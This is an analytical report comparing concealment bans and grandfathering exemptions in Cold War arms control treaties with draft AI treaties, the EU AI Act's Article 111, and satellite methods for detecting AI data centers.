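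The Americans did get the concealment ban to cover testing. A common understanding attached to SALT II applied it to every provision of the treaty, including those on testing, and specifically barred hiding the association between an ICBM and its launcher during a test. The treaty's counting rules depended on that association. Once a party had developed and tested a launcher for ICBMs, all its launchers of that type counted as ICBM launchers, so a party that concealed which launcher had fired a missile could have kept a whole type out of the totals. Another understanding barred encrypting telemetry when doing so impeded verification.

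The treaty dropped the "best efforts" duty, but the rules for the Standing Consultative Commission still reflected it. Article XVII(2)(c) of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by the American Presidency Project, required the commissioners to consider "unintended impeding of verification", whereas the corresponding paragraph of the 1975 draft mentioned only unintended interference with national technical means. A government could therefore complain about a cover without alleging bad faith, which is useful in a private forum, but the other government had no duty to remove it.

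### What SALT II dated and what it left undated

The new rule on silo shelters limited the exemption more than the definition did. It bars covering ICBM silos with shelters that impede verification. Its opening words, "in addition to the obligations provided for in paragraph 3", make it separate from the obligation in paragraph 3, which is the only one the exemption qualifies. A government therefore could not have defended a silo shelter by arguing that the practice was long-standing or, after the dispute over Minuteman, that the weather made the shelter necessary.

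Elsewhere the SALT II negotiators were much more careful about baselines than their predecessors. They replaced the loose limit on silo dimensions with a 32 percent cap on growth in volume, which is almost exactly what a silo gains if its diameter alone grows by 15 percent (1.15 × 1.15 = 1.3225). They defined a silo's "original" size, from which growth was measured, as its size on May 26, 1972, or on the day the launcher became operational, whichever was later. They listed the "current" test ranges, two in each country. They also required launchers for MIRVed missiles to look different from other launchers, but did not require changes to conversion programs already under way on the date of signature.

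The negotiators therefore knew how to set a date, but they left "current" practices undated. The exemption's position outside the brackets suggests that neither side was contesting it in late 1975, although the delegations had not formally agreed on the paragraph. Opening it to negotiation might have caused more difficulty than it was worth. To list current practices, each government would have had to describe its shipyards and factories to the other, and the Soviet government had refused even to define a heavy missile.

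The United States, like the Soviet Union, proposed usual-practice exemptions. SALT II bans ballistic missiles on ships, and an understanding adds that the ban does not affect "current practices for transporting ballistic missiles". That understanding began as an American statement of September 9, 1975. Later that month the United States proposed that a limit on spare missiles should require no changes in existing deployment or storage practices at soft launch sites (sites without silos) for ICBMs of types deployed before 1964. The American versions were better drafted, because each covers one activity and the proposal about spare missiles also specifies the sites and the age of the missile.

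SALT II never entered into force, so its revised rules on concealment were never tested under a binding treaty. Carter recalled the treaty from the Senate after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its volume on the negotiations.

### Named practices in named places

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required both governments to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Its concealment article, in the text published by the Reagan Library (1987), drops the word "deliberate" from the old formula, so a cover that impedes verification breaches the ban whatever its purpose. The article also replaces the reference to current practices with an exemption for cover or concealment "associated with normal training, maintenance and operations" within a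 deployment area, and gives environmental shelters as an example.

These changes belong together. Once purpose stopped mattering, a weather shelter would have been illegal unless the drafters exempted it by name.

The INF Treaty's exemption is narrower than the 1972 one in most respects but broader in one. The 1972 sentence does not protect a party that introduces a larger cover, whereas the INF Treaty's ban "does not apply" to the exempt practices. A crew could double the size of its shelters, and the other side had no ground for complaint if the work was normal maintenance in a deployment area. "Normal" is not a precise term either, but an analyst can compare a cover with what armies ordinarily do now, without knowing what Soviet crews were doing in May 1972.

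The exemption was also temporary, because it applied only in the deployment areas, which the parties had to eliminate along with the missiles.

None of this helped shipyards or factories, which had benefited most from the words "construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul". Read literally, a ban without the word "deliberate" might have prohibited every factory roof. The drafters dealt with production in other ways. The INF Treaty put permanent monitors at the gates of one plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed by the two governments in July 1991, also relied on its counting rules. An ICBM began to count when it first left the production facility, and a bomber when its airframe first came out of the building. Missiles and bombers still in production were therefore not counted, so a roof over them did little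 to impede verification of the treaty's numerical limits.

START I also reduced what a covered submarine yard could hide. SALT II counted a submarine's launchers from the start of sea trials, so a submarine could spend months fitting out under a tarpaulin before it appeared in the totals. START I counted the launchers from the day the submarine entered the water. It also banned underground facilities that missile submarines could reach. The US government's article-by-article analysis of START I, which FAS reprints, traces this ban to three such tunnels that were once under construction in the Soviet Union.

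The exemption, in Article IX(3) of the US State Department's *START Treaty*, has two parts. One covers "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas" and doesn't require them to be normal or related to maintenance. The other covers environmental shelters for strategic arms and sets no limit on their location. The treaty also forbids concealment at test ranges, and the text leaves open whether a weather shelter there would be exempt. For silos, START I reversed the SALT II rule on shelters. By 1991 that was a much smaller concession, because each side could send inspectors to count the warheads on ten deployed missiles a year and no longer had to infer the number from satellite images of the silo.

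Exempting concealment itself suited mobile missiles, which survive an attack because the attacker cannot find them. Neither government would have agreed to keep such missiles permanently in view.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in November 1990, follows the INF model but drops its limit on location. Article XV exempts cover and concealment associated with normal training, maintenance or operations anywhere in the treaty's area, from the Atlantic to the Urals. Tanks are kept in sheds and under camouflage nets much of the time, and armies train to hide them, so a narrower exemption would have been hard to comply with. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, returned to the START I wording in its Article X, but it mentions only ICBM bases, not deployment areas.

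| Agreement | Protected practice | Place | Baseline | Compensating duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices | Anywhere | "Current", with no date | None |
| SALT II (1979) | Same as SALT I | Anywhere, but no help for silo shelters | "Current", with no date | None |
| INF (1987) | Cover during normal training, maintenance and operations, including environmental shelters | Deployment areas | None; the test is what is "normal" | Display of longer-range mobile missiles on request, for up to three years |
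| CFE (1990) | Cover during normal training, maintenance or operations | Anywhere in the treaty's area | None; the test is what is "normal" | None specific to cover; general inspections |
| START I (1991) | Any cover at the named places; environmental shelters | ICBM bases and deployment areas; no limit for shelters | None | Display of mobile launchers and bombers on request |
| New START (2010) | Any cover at the named places; environmental shelters | ICBM bases; no limit for shelters | None | No display on request; up to 18 inspections a year |

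No treaty after SALT II makes a cover's legality depend on what a state was doing on a past date. This was probably the most useful change, because it removed the kind of question that the SCC had been unable to answer about Minuteman and would have faced over the nets at Soviet test ranges.

START I took another approach and converted some established practices into numerical limits. The treaty limited spare missiles and loading equipment at silo bases to prevent quick reloading. For each base, a party could choose either two spare missiles with six sets of loading equipment or four spare missiles with two sets. According to the American analysis, the drafters included these options to accommodate existing Soviet practices. Soviet crews could go on working much as before, and American analysts could check a number without having to reconstruct what Soviet practice had been.

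### Display on request

START I let each side keep mobile launchers under roofs but required it to bring them out when the other side asked. The idea came from the INF Treaty, which applied it to road-mobile missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometers. In 1987 that meant the Soviet SS-25. The INF Treaty did not limit the SS-25, but SS-25 garrisons would have been a good place to hide the banned SS-20. Under the INF Treaty, each side could make six requests a year. After a request, the owner had six hours to open the roofs and move the missiles into the open, and had to keep them there until twelve hours after the request.

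The START I version first limited where launchers could be. A road-mobile launcher had to be based in a "restricted area" of at most five square kilometers, with no more than ten launchers. The owner declared how many launchers belonged to each area and could not build structures with room for more. The restricted areas lay inside a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers, slightly smaller than Greece, where launchers could move for training. The roofs could therefore hide which launchers were present, but could not shelter a much larger force than the owner had declared.

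The side that wanted to look then sent a request naming one or more restricted areas, which all had to belong to a single base and together hold at most 10 percent of the owner's deployed road-mobile launchers. Within 12 hours, the owner had to open the roofs of all the launcher shelters in those areas and put each launcher beside its shelter or halfway out of it. The display lasted until 18 hours after the request, so a satellite had at least six hours to pass overhead.

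The same article covered missile trains and heavy bombers. The owner had to pull each requested train completely out of its shelter. One request could cover up to eight parking sites, with no more than two in any one rail garrison. For bombers, a request covered a whole air base. Aircraft that crews could not readily move because of maintenance or operations could stay inside, but the owner had to identify them within 12 hours.

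Each side had seven requests a year to divide among road launchers, trains and bombers, and could not pick the same base more than twice. Suppose a country had 300 road-mobile launchers, ten in each of 30 restricted areas. One request could cover three areas. If the other side spent all seven requests on road launchers, it could see the home areas of 210 launchers, or 70 percent of the force, in a year. It would have seen fewer launchers than that, because the duty applied only to those in the area at the time and not to those away on training.

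A display was a fairly weak test on its own, because twelve hours is long enough to drive a surplus launcher elsewhere, though moving it would have exposed it on the roads. The treaty backed up the displays with inspections, serial numbers on mobile missiles, and permanent monitors at the plants that made them. A government planning to cheat would have had to hide extra missiles from all these checks at once.

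START I allowed roofs, but the American analysis notes that its display rule in effect required builders to design them to open. This reversed the 1972 exemption in SALT I, under which the ban on concealment did not require anyone to change how they built things.

The owner could also refuse display requests at certain times. Equipo Nizkor's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, another copy of START I, contains the rules on dispersals, in which mobile launchers leave their bases together. During an exercise dispersal, the other side could not request displays at the bases involved. Such exercises could last 30 days at most, and each side could hold only two in any two calendar years. In a crisis, a party could declare an operational dispersal and suspend all displays and most inspections for as long as it liked. In return, the other side got only up to two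 extra requests in the 30 days after the dispersal ended. The only restraint on this very large exception was a statement that such dispersals would occur rarely. But a government had to announce that it was using the exception, which would itself have been alarming.

The two governments let START I expire in December 2009. New START replaced START I's displays with up to 18 on-site inspections a year, which were more informative but depended on the host letting people in. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The parties had already used the single extension New START allowed, and it expired on February 5, 2026. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to respect the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but his offer did not include inspections. The INF Treaty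 had ended earlier, in August 2019, when the United States' withdrawal took effect. The United States had accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, and the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* dates President Trump's announcement that he would withdraw to October 20, 2018.

### Soviet tanks in the navy

Two later disputes involved exemptions for particular forces or for routine activity. Both concerned transparency, meaning what a state must count or announce, rather than a ban on concealment. They still show how governments behave when an exemption depends on a category they control.

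The CFE Treaty set ceilings on tanks, armored combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Article III, in the University of Oslo's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)*, counts all such equipment in the treaty's area unless it falls into certain categories "in a manner consistent with a State Party's normal practices". These categories include equipment still in manufacture and museum pieces, but not equipment in naval service.

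When the signatories exchanged data in November 1990, the Soviet figures left out the equipment of naval infantry and coastal defense units. The Soviet military had recently transferred three motor rifle divisions from the army to coastal defense. Soviet officials argued that the mandate for the negotiations had excluded naval forces, so the treaty did not limit the navy's equipment. The other signatories answered that, under Article III, a tank counted based on its type and location, regardless of which service owned it.

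The treaty's text supported the other signatories' argument better than the Soviet one. It counts "all" equipment in the listed types and sets out its own exceptions, even though the mandate had kept naval forces out of the talks. The timing of the transfers also made the Soviet argument look like an afterthought.

The dispute held up ratification until June 14, 1991, when the Soviet Union made a binding commitment covering 933 tanks, 1,725 armored combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces in the two forces. It agreed to count this equipment under the treaty's ceilings and to make offsetting cuts. The tanks came to about 7 percent of the 13,150 that the Soviet Union could keep, so the evasion would have been significant but not decisive. An AI agreement that exempts a class of operator could be evaded the same way, because a transfer between services requires only an order and changes nothing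 that a satellite can photograph. The other governments detected the Soviet transfer because they already had good estimates of the army's equipment and could see that some of it was missing from the figures.

Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in December 2007 and withdrew on November 7, 2023. The NATO members then suspended their own participation.

### Exercises without notice

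The Vienna Document is a politically binding agreement on military openness among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Under the 2011 version, a state must announce a military exercise at least 42 days ahead if it involves 9,000 or more troops, and must invite observers if it involves 13,000 or more. An exception covers exercises that commanders call without advance notice to the troops taking part. The state need only announce these when they begin, and need not invite observers unless they last more than 72 hours.

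The exception is justified because an army tests its readiness by surprising its own soldiers, which it cannot do if it must give 56 other governments six weeks' notice. But the drafters set no limit on the size or frequency of these exercises. START I had capped both the frequency and length of exercise dispersals, and a similar cap would probably have been workable here.

Russia began using the exception on a large scale in 2013. On February 26, 2014, Putin ordered a surprise readiness check of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia, which ran until March 3. Russian forces began seizing Crimea on February 27. NATO counted at least 18 large exercises of this kind in the three years to the end of 2015, some with more than 100,000 troops.

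Russian officials said that these were ordinary checks of combat readiness, that they complied with the Vienna Document, and that the February 2014 check had nothing to do with Ukraine. The claim about Ukraine is not credible, given the dates. The claim of compliance is stronger on the 42 days' notice, from which the text plainly exempts surprise exercises, than on observers, because the exercise ran from February 26 to March 3, well over 72 hours. Western governments also accused Russia of splitting large exercises into smaller ones under separate commands to keep each below the thresholds.

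NATO members proposed changing the Vienna Document to lower its thresholds and tighten its rules for surprise exercises. Russia refused to negotiate on the changes, saying it saw no point in modernizing the document while NATO pursued a policy of containing Russia. The document has no expiry date and formally remains in effect, but Russia stopped taking part in its annual exchange of military information in 2023.

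## Concealment and grandfathering in AI laws and treaty drafts

No treaty yet limits the training of AI models, but researchers have drafted some. Two of the most detailed drafts are connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. Both repeat the 1972 ban on deliberate concealment but leave out the sentence that protected current practices.

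### The ban without the exemption

The earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with anything like current methods. Under *Article X* of the draft, each party promises not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". This is almost exactly the wording of SALT I, but the paragraph omits the exemption that followed it there.

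In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They changed only "Treaty" to "Agreement" in the concealment ban. In their article-by-article commentary, they explain that they borrowed Article X's language on national technical means (NTM) from the ABM Treaty, and they quote that treaty's duties to use NTM and not to interfere with the other side's. They do not discuss the concealment ban or explain why they omitted the exemption.

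The drafters probably saw the exemption, because the ABM Treaty has it in the same paragraph as the ban. The word "deliberate" also suggests a source from the SALT period, since the INF Treaty dropped it in 1987. The drafters may have left out the exemption because "construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul" had no obvious meaning for computing, or they may have wanted the strictest ban available.

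The AI drafts differ from the arms control treaties, which paired their bans on concealment with protection either for current practices or for named kinds of cover. Under the AI drafts, a government accused of concealment could defend itself only by citing its motives, as the United States did over the Minuteman shelters.

Motive would matter much more often under the AI drafts, because they define NTM very broadly. *Article II* of the book's draft includes "satellite, aerial, cyber, signals, imagery (including thermal)" and other remote sensing, and Scher and colleagues use the same list. Encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, hides nothing from a satellite camera but a great deal from an agency that intercepts communications or breaks into networks. Companies encrypt their data deliberately to keep outsiders from reading it.

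If "deliberate concealment" means hiding anything on purpose, it covers ordinary encryption, and most of the world's banks and cloud companies are concealing. Ordinary encryption is lawful if the term covers only hiding that is meant to frustrate verification. SALT II defines the term in this narrower sense. Scher and colleagues define twenty terms, but concealment is not one of them. The narrower meaning is more sensible but hard to apply, because a government hiding a banned training run could use the same encryption software as a hospital.

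Including cyber operations also changes the duty not to interfere with NTM. If a foreign intelligence service is watching a data center through a software flaw and the operator fixes the flaw, the draft, read literally, might treat the repair as interference. The drafters surely did not intend this, since Scher and colleagues also recommend better security for AI projects, to keep the technology from terrorists and rogue states. Both drafts require parties to use NTM consistently with international law, which might exclude some break-ins, but lawyers disagree about which ones. Restoring the 1972 exemption would not solve this, because that exemption qualified only the ban on concealment.

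The two drafts would settle such disputes differently. The book's draft creates an international agency whose 15-member Executive Council could find a violation by majority vote. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with only the United States and China and acts by consensus. Either of them could therefore block a finding against itself, which no other country could do, and an argument between them over encryption could drag on as the arguments in the SCC did.

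The stakes would also be higher than in the SCC. After finding any violation, the council could call for sanctions, require a country to give up hardware, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes. Article XII does not list concealment among the breaches that justify such action, but a government could treat unexplained secrecy as evidence of a breach that is listed.

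### Computing limits and protected secrets

Governments under either draft would depend on NTM less than they did under SALT I, because both drafts provide for inspectors. Both ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. That limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Developers must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance. Under the book's draft, a developer may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, whereas Scher and colleagues' draft requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.

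Both drafts also require governments to declare where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. This monitoring includes resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use, and rerunning some of the declared work to check that the results match. If the monitors cannot get enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. Encryption at a declared site is therefore mainly for the inspectors to deal with, and the concealment ban matters most at undeclared sites.

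Such sites could be fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours, 1,000 in about 12 days, and 16 in two years. They rate satellite and aerial surveillance as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 or more, somewhat useful at 1,000, and of no use at 100. A cluster of 1,000 could therefore be hard to see from above and still break the main rule in less than two weeks. This may be why the drafters wanted NTM to include signals and cyber collection.

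A separate, more precise rule in Article V forbids parties from splitting up, concealing or reassigning chips to evade the duty to declare them. Because the rule applies only to chips, and only when the purpose is to evade declaration, it would not affect a bank that encrypts its customers' payments.

The drafts protect secrets mostly by restricting what officials may do with information after they receive it. The agency's staff get supervised access to training data, with a log of who viewed what and safeguards against copying. Scher and colleagues also forbid inspectors to remove data or storage devices from a training facility. Their commentary mentions health records, trade secrets, classified material and banking data as reasons for these precautions. After a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site), inspectors may pass on only information relevant to the agreement. The host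 government must admit them within 24 hours, but it has a say in choosing them and need not accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

Scher and colleagues would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at facilities that matter to national security. They expect armies and intelligence agencies to object to monitoring, and acknowledge that other parties might think special treatment unfair. This is the closest either draft comes to letting a host keep something out of view, but it applies to inspections and does not limit the concealment ban.

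The drafts differ most on who sees the information. Under the book's draft, the agency keeps what it learns about a declared training run confidential unless it finds a violation. Under the later draft, the technical body passes everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. That helps the two governments check each other, but a French or Japanese developer would be hard to persuade, because its training code could end up with the governments of its two largest foreign competitors. Both drafts also override confidentiality agreements that would stop an employee from reporting a violation.

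### Existing chips and models

Neither draft grandfathers chips. Governments have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find all the larger clusters and move them into declared facilities, and must update the register at least every 90 days. Even broken chips count until officials certify their destruction. Scher and colleagues explain that monitoring only new chips would not be enough because the danger comes from the total number of unmonitored chips. However, their appendix sets a slower timetable than their treaty text, allowing two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 H100s. A large data center can usually stay where it is, under the same owner, as long as it accepts monitoring.

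Existing models get much more protection. The drafts ban training runs above the limit but not the possession or use of models that have already been trained. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released many of them for anyone to download, so a ban on their use would be impossible to enforce. The drafts do restrict further training. Any training of a model created before the agreement counts as "post-training" and is limited to 10²³ FLOP per run.

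This form of grandfathering is well designed in that it has a clear baseline, the date the agreement takes effect, and limits how far the owner can improve the exempt model. But the limit applies to each run, so a developer could ask for several runs in succession, and the inspectors would have to notice the pattern and refuse. The drafts also do not cover a model that is half-trained on the starting date. They have no provision like the Interim Agreement's for launchers already under construction, so a developer would probably have to stop training and keep the unfinished model.

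In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed much stricter rules for existing models. The proposal also set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, but would ban the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above it. A company would have to stop running a model above the limit even if it had trained the model before the treaty, and users would have to delete downloaded copies.

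Miotti's draft has no clause on national technical means of verification or on concealment, so a usual-practice exemption would have nothing to qualify. The draft requires states to report their own large concentrations of advanced chips, under a procedure that must also make it possible to detect secret facilities. It leaves most of the details to later negotiations, including the rules for outside investigators. Hiding a data center would still break the duty to report chips, but a state that reported its chips and then made the site hard to observe might not break any specific rule.

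### Article 111 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already includes grandfathering. The Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Article 111 covers products already on sale when the rules began to apply. The EU amended the article in July 2026. The table below follows the new text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* and takes the dates for high-risk systems from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

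| Product | On the market before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) | Exempt until a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems that are regulated products or their safety components | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2026) | Exempt until a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | Same dates as other high-risk systems | Must comply by August 2, 2030, even without a change |
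| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Must comply by August 2, 2027 |
| Systems that generate synthetic text, sound or images | August 2, 2026 (new provision) | Had to meet the rule on marking their output by December 2, 2026 |
| Components of certain large EU databases | August 2, 2027 | Must comply by December 31, 2030 |

The EU AI Act's outright prohibitions apply to every system, whatever its age. General-purpose models get extra time but no permanent exemption. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), the European Commission's guidelines define these as models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. A developer that released one on August 1, 2025, got two years to meet the transparency and copyright rules.

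The Commission proposed the amendment on November 19, 2025, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legislators then rushed to pass it before the original deadline of August 2, 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case. It took effect six days before that deadline. The delay gave companies more time to prepare, but it also enlarged the group of exempt systems, since every high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date can now claim the exemption.

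The preamble to the amending regulation broadens the exemption further. A company that lawfully sold at least one unit before the cutoff may keep selling units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. The rule resembles a usual-practice exemption in that it protects a design the company can reproduce indefinitely.

Suppose two companies make similar software that ranks job applicants for private employers. The first sells one copy in the EU on December 1, 2027, and the second makes its first sale a day later. The first company can keep selling the same design to new customers for years without the assessment that the second must complete. Under the original cutoff, both would have missed the exemption by about 16 months.

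The first company therefore has a reason to release its software early, perhaps before it is ready, and then to avoid any change that a regulator might call significant, possibly including changes that would make the software fairer or safer. The advantage may not last long, since software from 2027 will age quickly and some customers will insist on software that meets the new rules. But the company also has a reason to describe each update as minor, much as American officials described the new radars at Thule and Fylingdales as replacements for old ones.

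Article 111 is a market rule, and it gives nobody a right to hide anything from a regulator or a foreign government. It helps with designing cutoffs but offers little guidance on concealment. Its baseline is easier to establish than SALT I's, because a sale leaves contracts and invoices, and the customer has copies.

An international training limit would create a stronger incentive to finish training early. Under the MIRI drafts, a developer that finished a run of 10²⁶ FLOP the day before the agreement took effect could keep using the model, while a competitor that started the next day would be limited to a hundredth of that compute. Negotiations would probably give developers months or years of warning. A training run can also end without any public trace, so a developer could finish after the deadline and claim an earlier date. Miotti's ban on possession and use would remove the incentive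 to rush, but only by requiring people to give up models they already have.

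## Data-center buildings and their existing security

The building that houses a training run is much harder to hide than the run itself, which can end without leaving a public trace. The largest AI data centers can draw as much power as a mid-sized city, and nearly all of it turns into heat that the operator has to remove. The fans, generators and electrical equipment usually stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. Companies already block parts of this view, mostly for reasons unrelated to treaties, and they guard their buildings closely. If governments copied the SALT I ban on concealment, they would have to decide which of these practices could continue.

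### What outsiders can observe

The research group Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of power for computing equipment. Cooling and other overhead bring the total to 19.6 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of about 11 GW. The largest site by power, Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, accounts for a little over 1 GW.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts usually learn of a site from the news, a company announcement or a database, and then look for it in satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation connecting the site to the grid.

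Cooling equipment is the most useful of these for estimating size. The analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. Using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, they estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They multiply this by the number of units and allow for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the power available to the computers. To estimate the chips from the power, they consider who owns the site and which chips that company has been buying.

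At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, that is 48,160 tons of cooling, or about 212 MW.

Air quality permits can help estimate a data center's power capacity. American data centers normally need one for their diesel generators, and the application often lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators have usually bought enough backup power to run the whole site, though this is less true of the largest AI data centers. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources, which gave estimates of 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

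Analysts can also tell whether a building is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia whose chips have an estimated combined performance equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Moving fans leave colored streaks in satellite images, which were part of the evidence that the first building was operating in June 2025. Nine months later, water vapor above the cooling towers suggested that it still was. At another building the analysts also noted parked cars, and for a third they used a local government's notice of completion. So the method works in a country that publishes much less than the United States, although it still benefits from what local officials choose to announce.

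Photographs taken during construction can show what a finished roof will hide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests that a building's foundations may indicate how many rows of computers it will hold. The same study checked company announcements against images of a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, the developer, Khazna, reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows that workers had not finished the foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its press releases would have misled a foreign government that relied on them.

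Thermal sensors record heat, which ordinary satellite photographs do not, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends trying them on data centers. It mentions HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, which can distinguish features about 3.5 meters across. That resolution is too coarse to count small fans but probably fine enough to pick out a hot roof or a bank of chillers.

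Electricity and sales records can help too, if someone will share them. A utility can easily see a data center's heavy, steady load, but smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines draw similar loads. A foreign government would also need the utility's cooperation or a spy to get this information. Chip sales give a rough check on the total. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI's finding that it could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could then still be very large, with up to about a million chips.

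### How reliable the estimates are

Epoch AI checked its cooling model against other evidence, such as known numbers of chips, and found that the predictions fell between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values. This range probably slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because the analysts adjusted the model using some of the same reference data. Epoch AI also estimates that its figure for a site's computing power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time, which for an estimate of 100 MW means a range of roughly 71 to 140 MW. Judging by product specifications, an estimate could in principle be wrong by a factor of two.

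This is accurate enough to show that a site is very large, but not to verify a precise limit on chips. It also depends on recognizing the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data-center building is a more serious problem because it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, yet it has no obvious cooling fans outside and the cooling model does not cover it. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

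Epoch AI estimates that its catalog includes 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Coverage is incomplete partly because of the limits of satellites and partly because Epoch AI has concentrated on large American sites and generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. A data center's absence from the catalog therefore does not necessarily mean it is hidden.

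Size matters most in whether a data center can be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At that scale, a data center needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. A data center with 1,000 H100s can use chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container. The 10 MW figure rests on a single experiment, in which a program for classifying satellite images found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may well do better, but none of the owners was trying to hide a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think an owner who tried might be able to hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although it would be difficult at the top of that range.

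Researchers who design verification systems therefore do not rely mainly on satellites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to monitoring devices, whistleblowers and intelligence work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret buildings. But a government that suspects the chip records are incomplete would still want a clear view of the buildings.

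### Secrecy about sites

Data halls generally have no windows, because computers don't need daylight and windows let in heat and make break-ins easier. The lack of windows hides almost nothing from satellites, which photograph the roof. Moving the cooling and power equipment indoors hides more. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors already. In hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, builders may put substations indoors to control the temperature, and elsewhere they may enclose transformers to reduce noise. Chinese substations are often inside a rectangular building with only the cables showing.

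A company that generates its own electricity leaves less of a record with the local utility, but its generators may be visible from outside. In spring 2025, campaigners commissioned a flight over xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The photographs showed 35 gas turbines, whereas the Federation of American Scientists says the company had permits for 15. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Outsiders learned more about this site from its on-site power than they would have from a utility connection. Some American legislators now want data centers to supply part of their own power so that other customers do not bear the cost.

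Companies also keep quiet about where they are building. Google publishes a list of its data centers, but no complete public list exists for the industry. Even when Epoch AI knows a site well, it often cannot find out which AI company rents the computers. Developers commonly use project names during planning, such as "Project Tango" for a proposed 200-acre data center and warehouse site in Palm Beach County, Florida (Miami Herald, 2026). Others apply through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. In 2018, officials in Midlothian, Texas, approved tax breaks for a data center proposed by Sharka LLC, and only later disclosed that the company belonged to Google.

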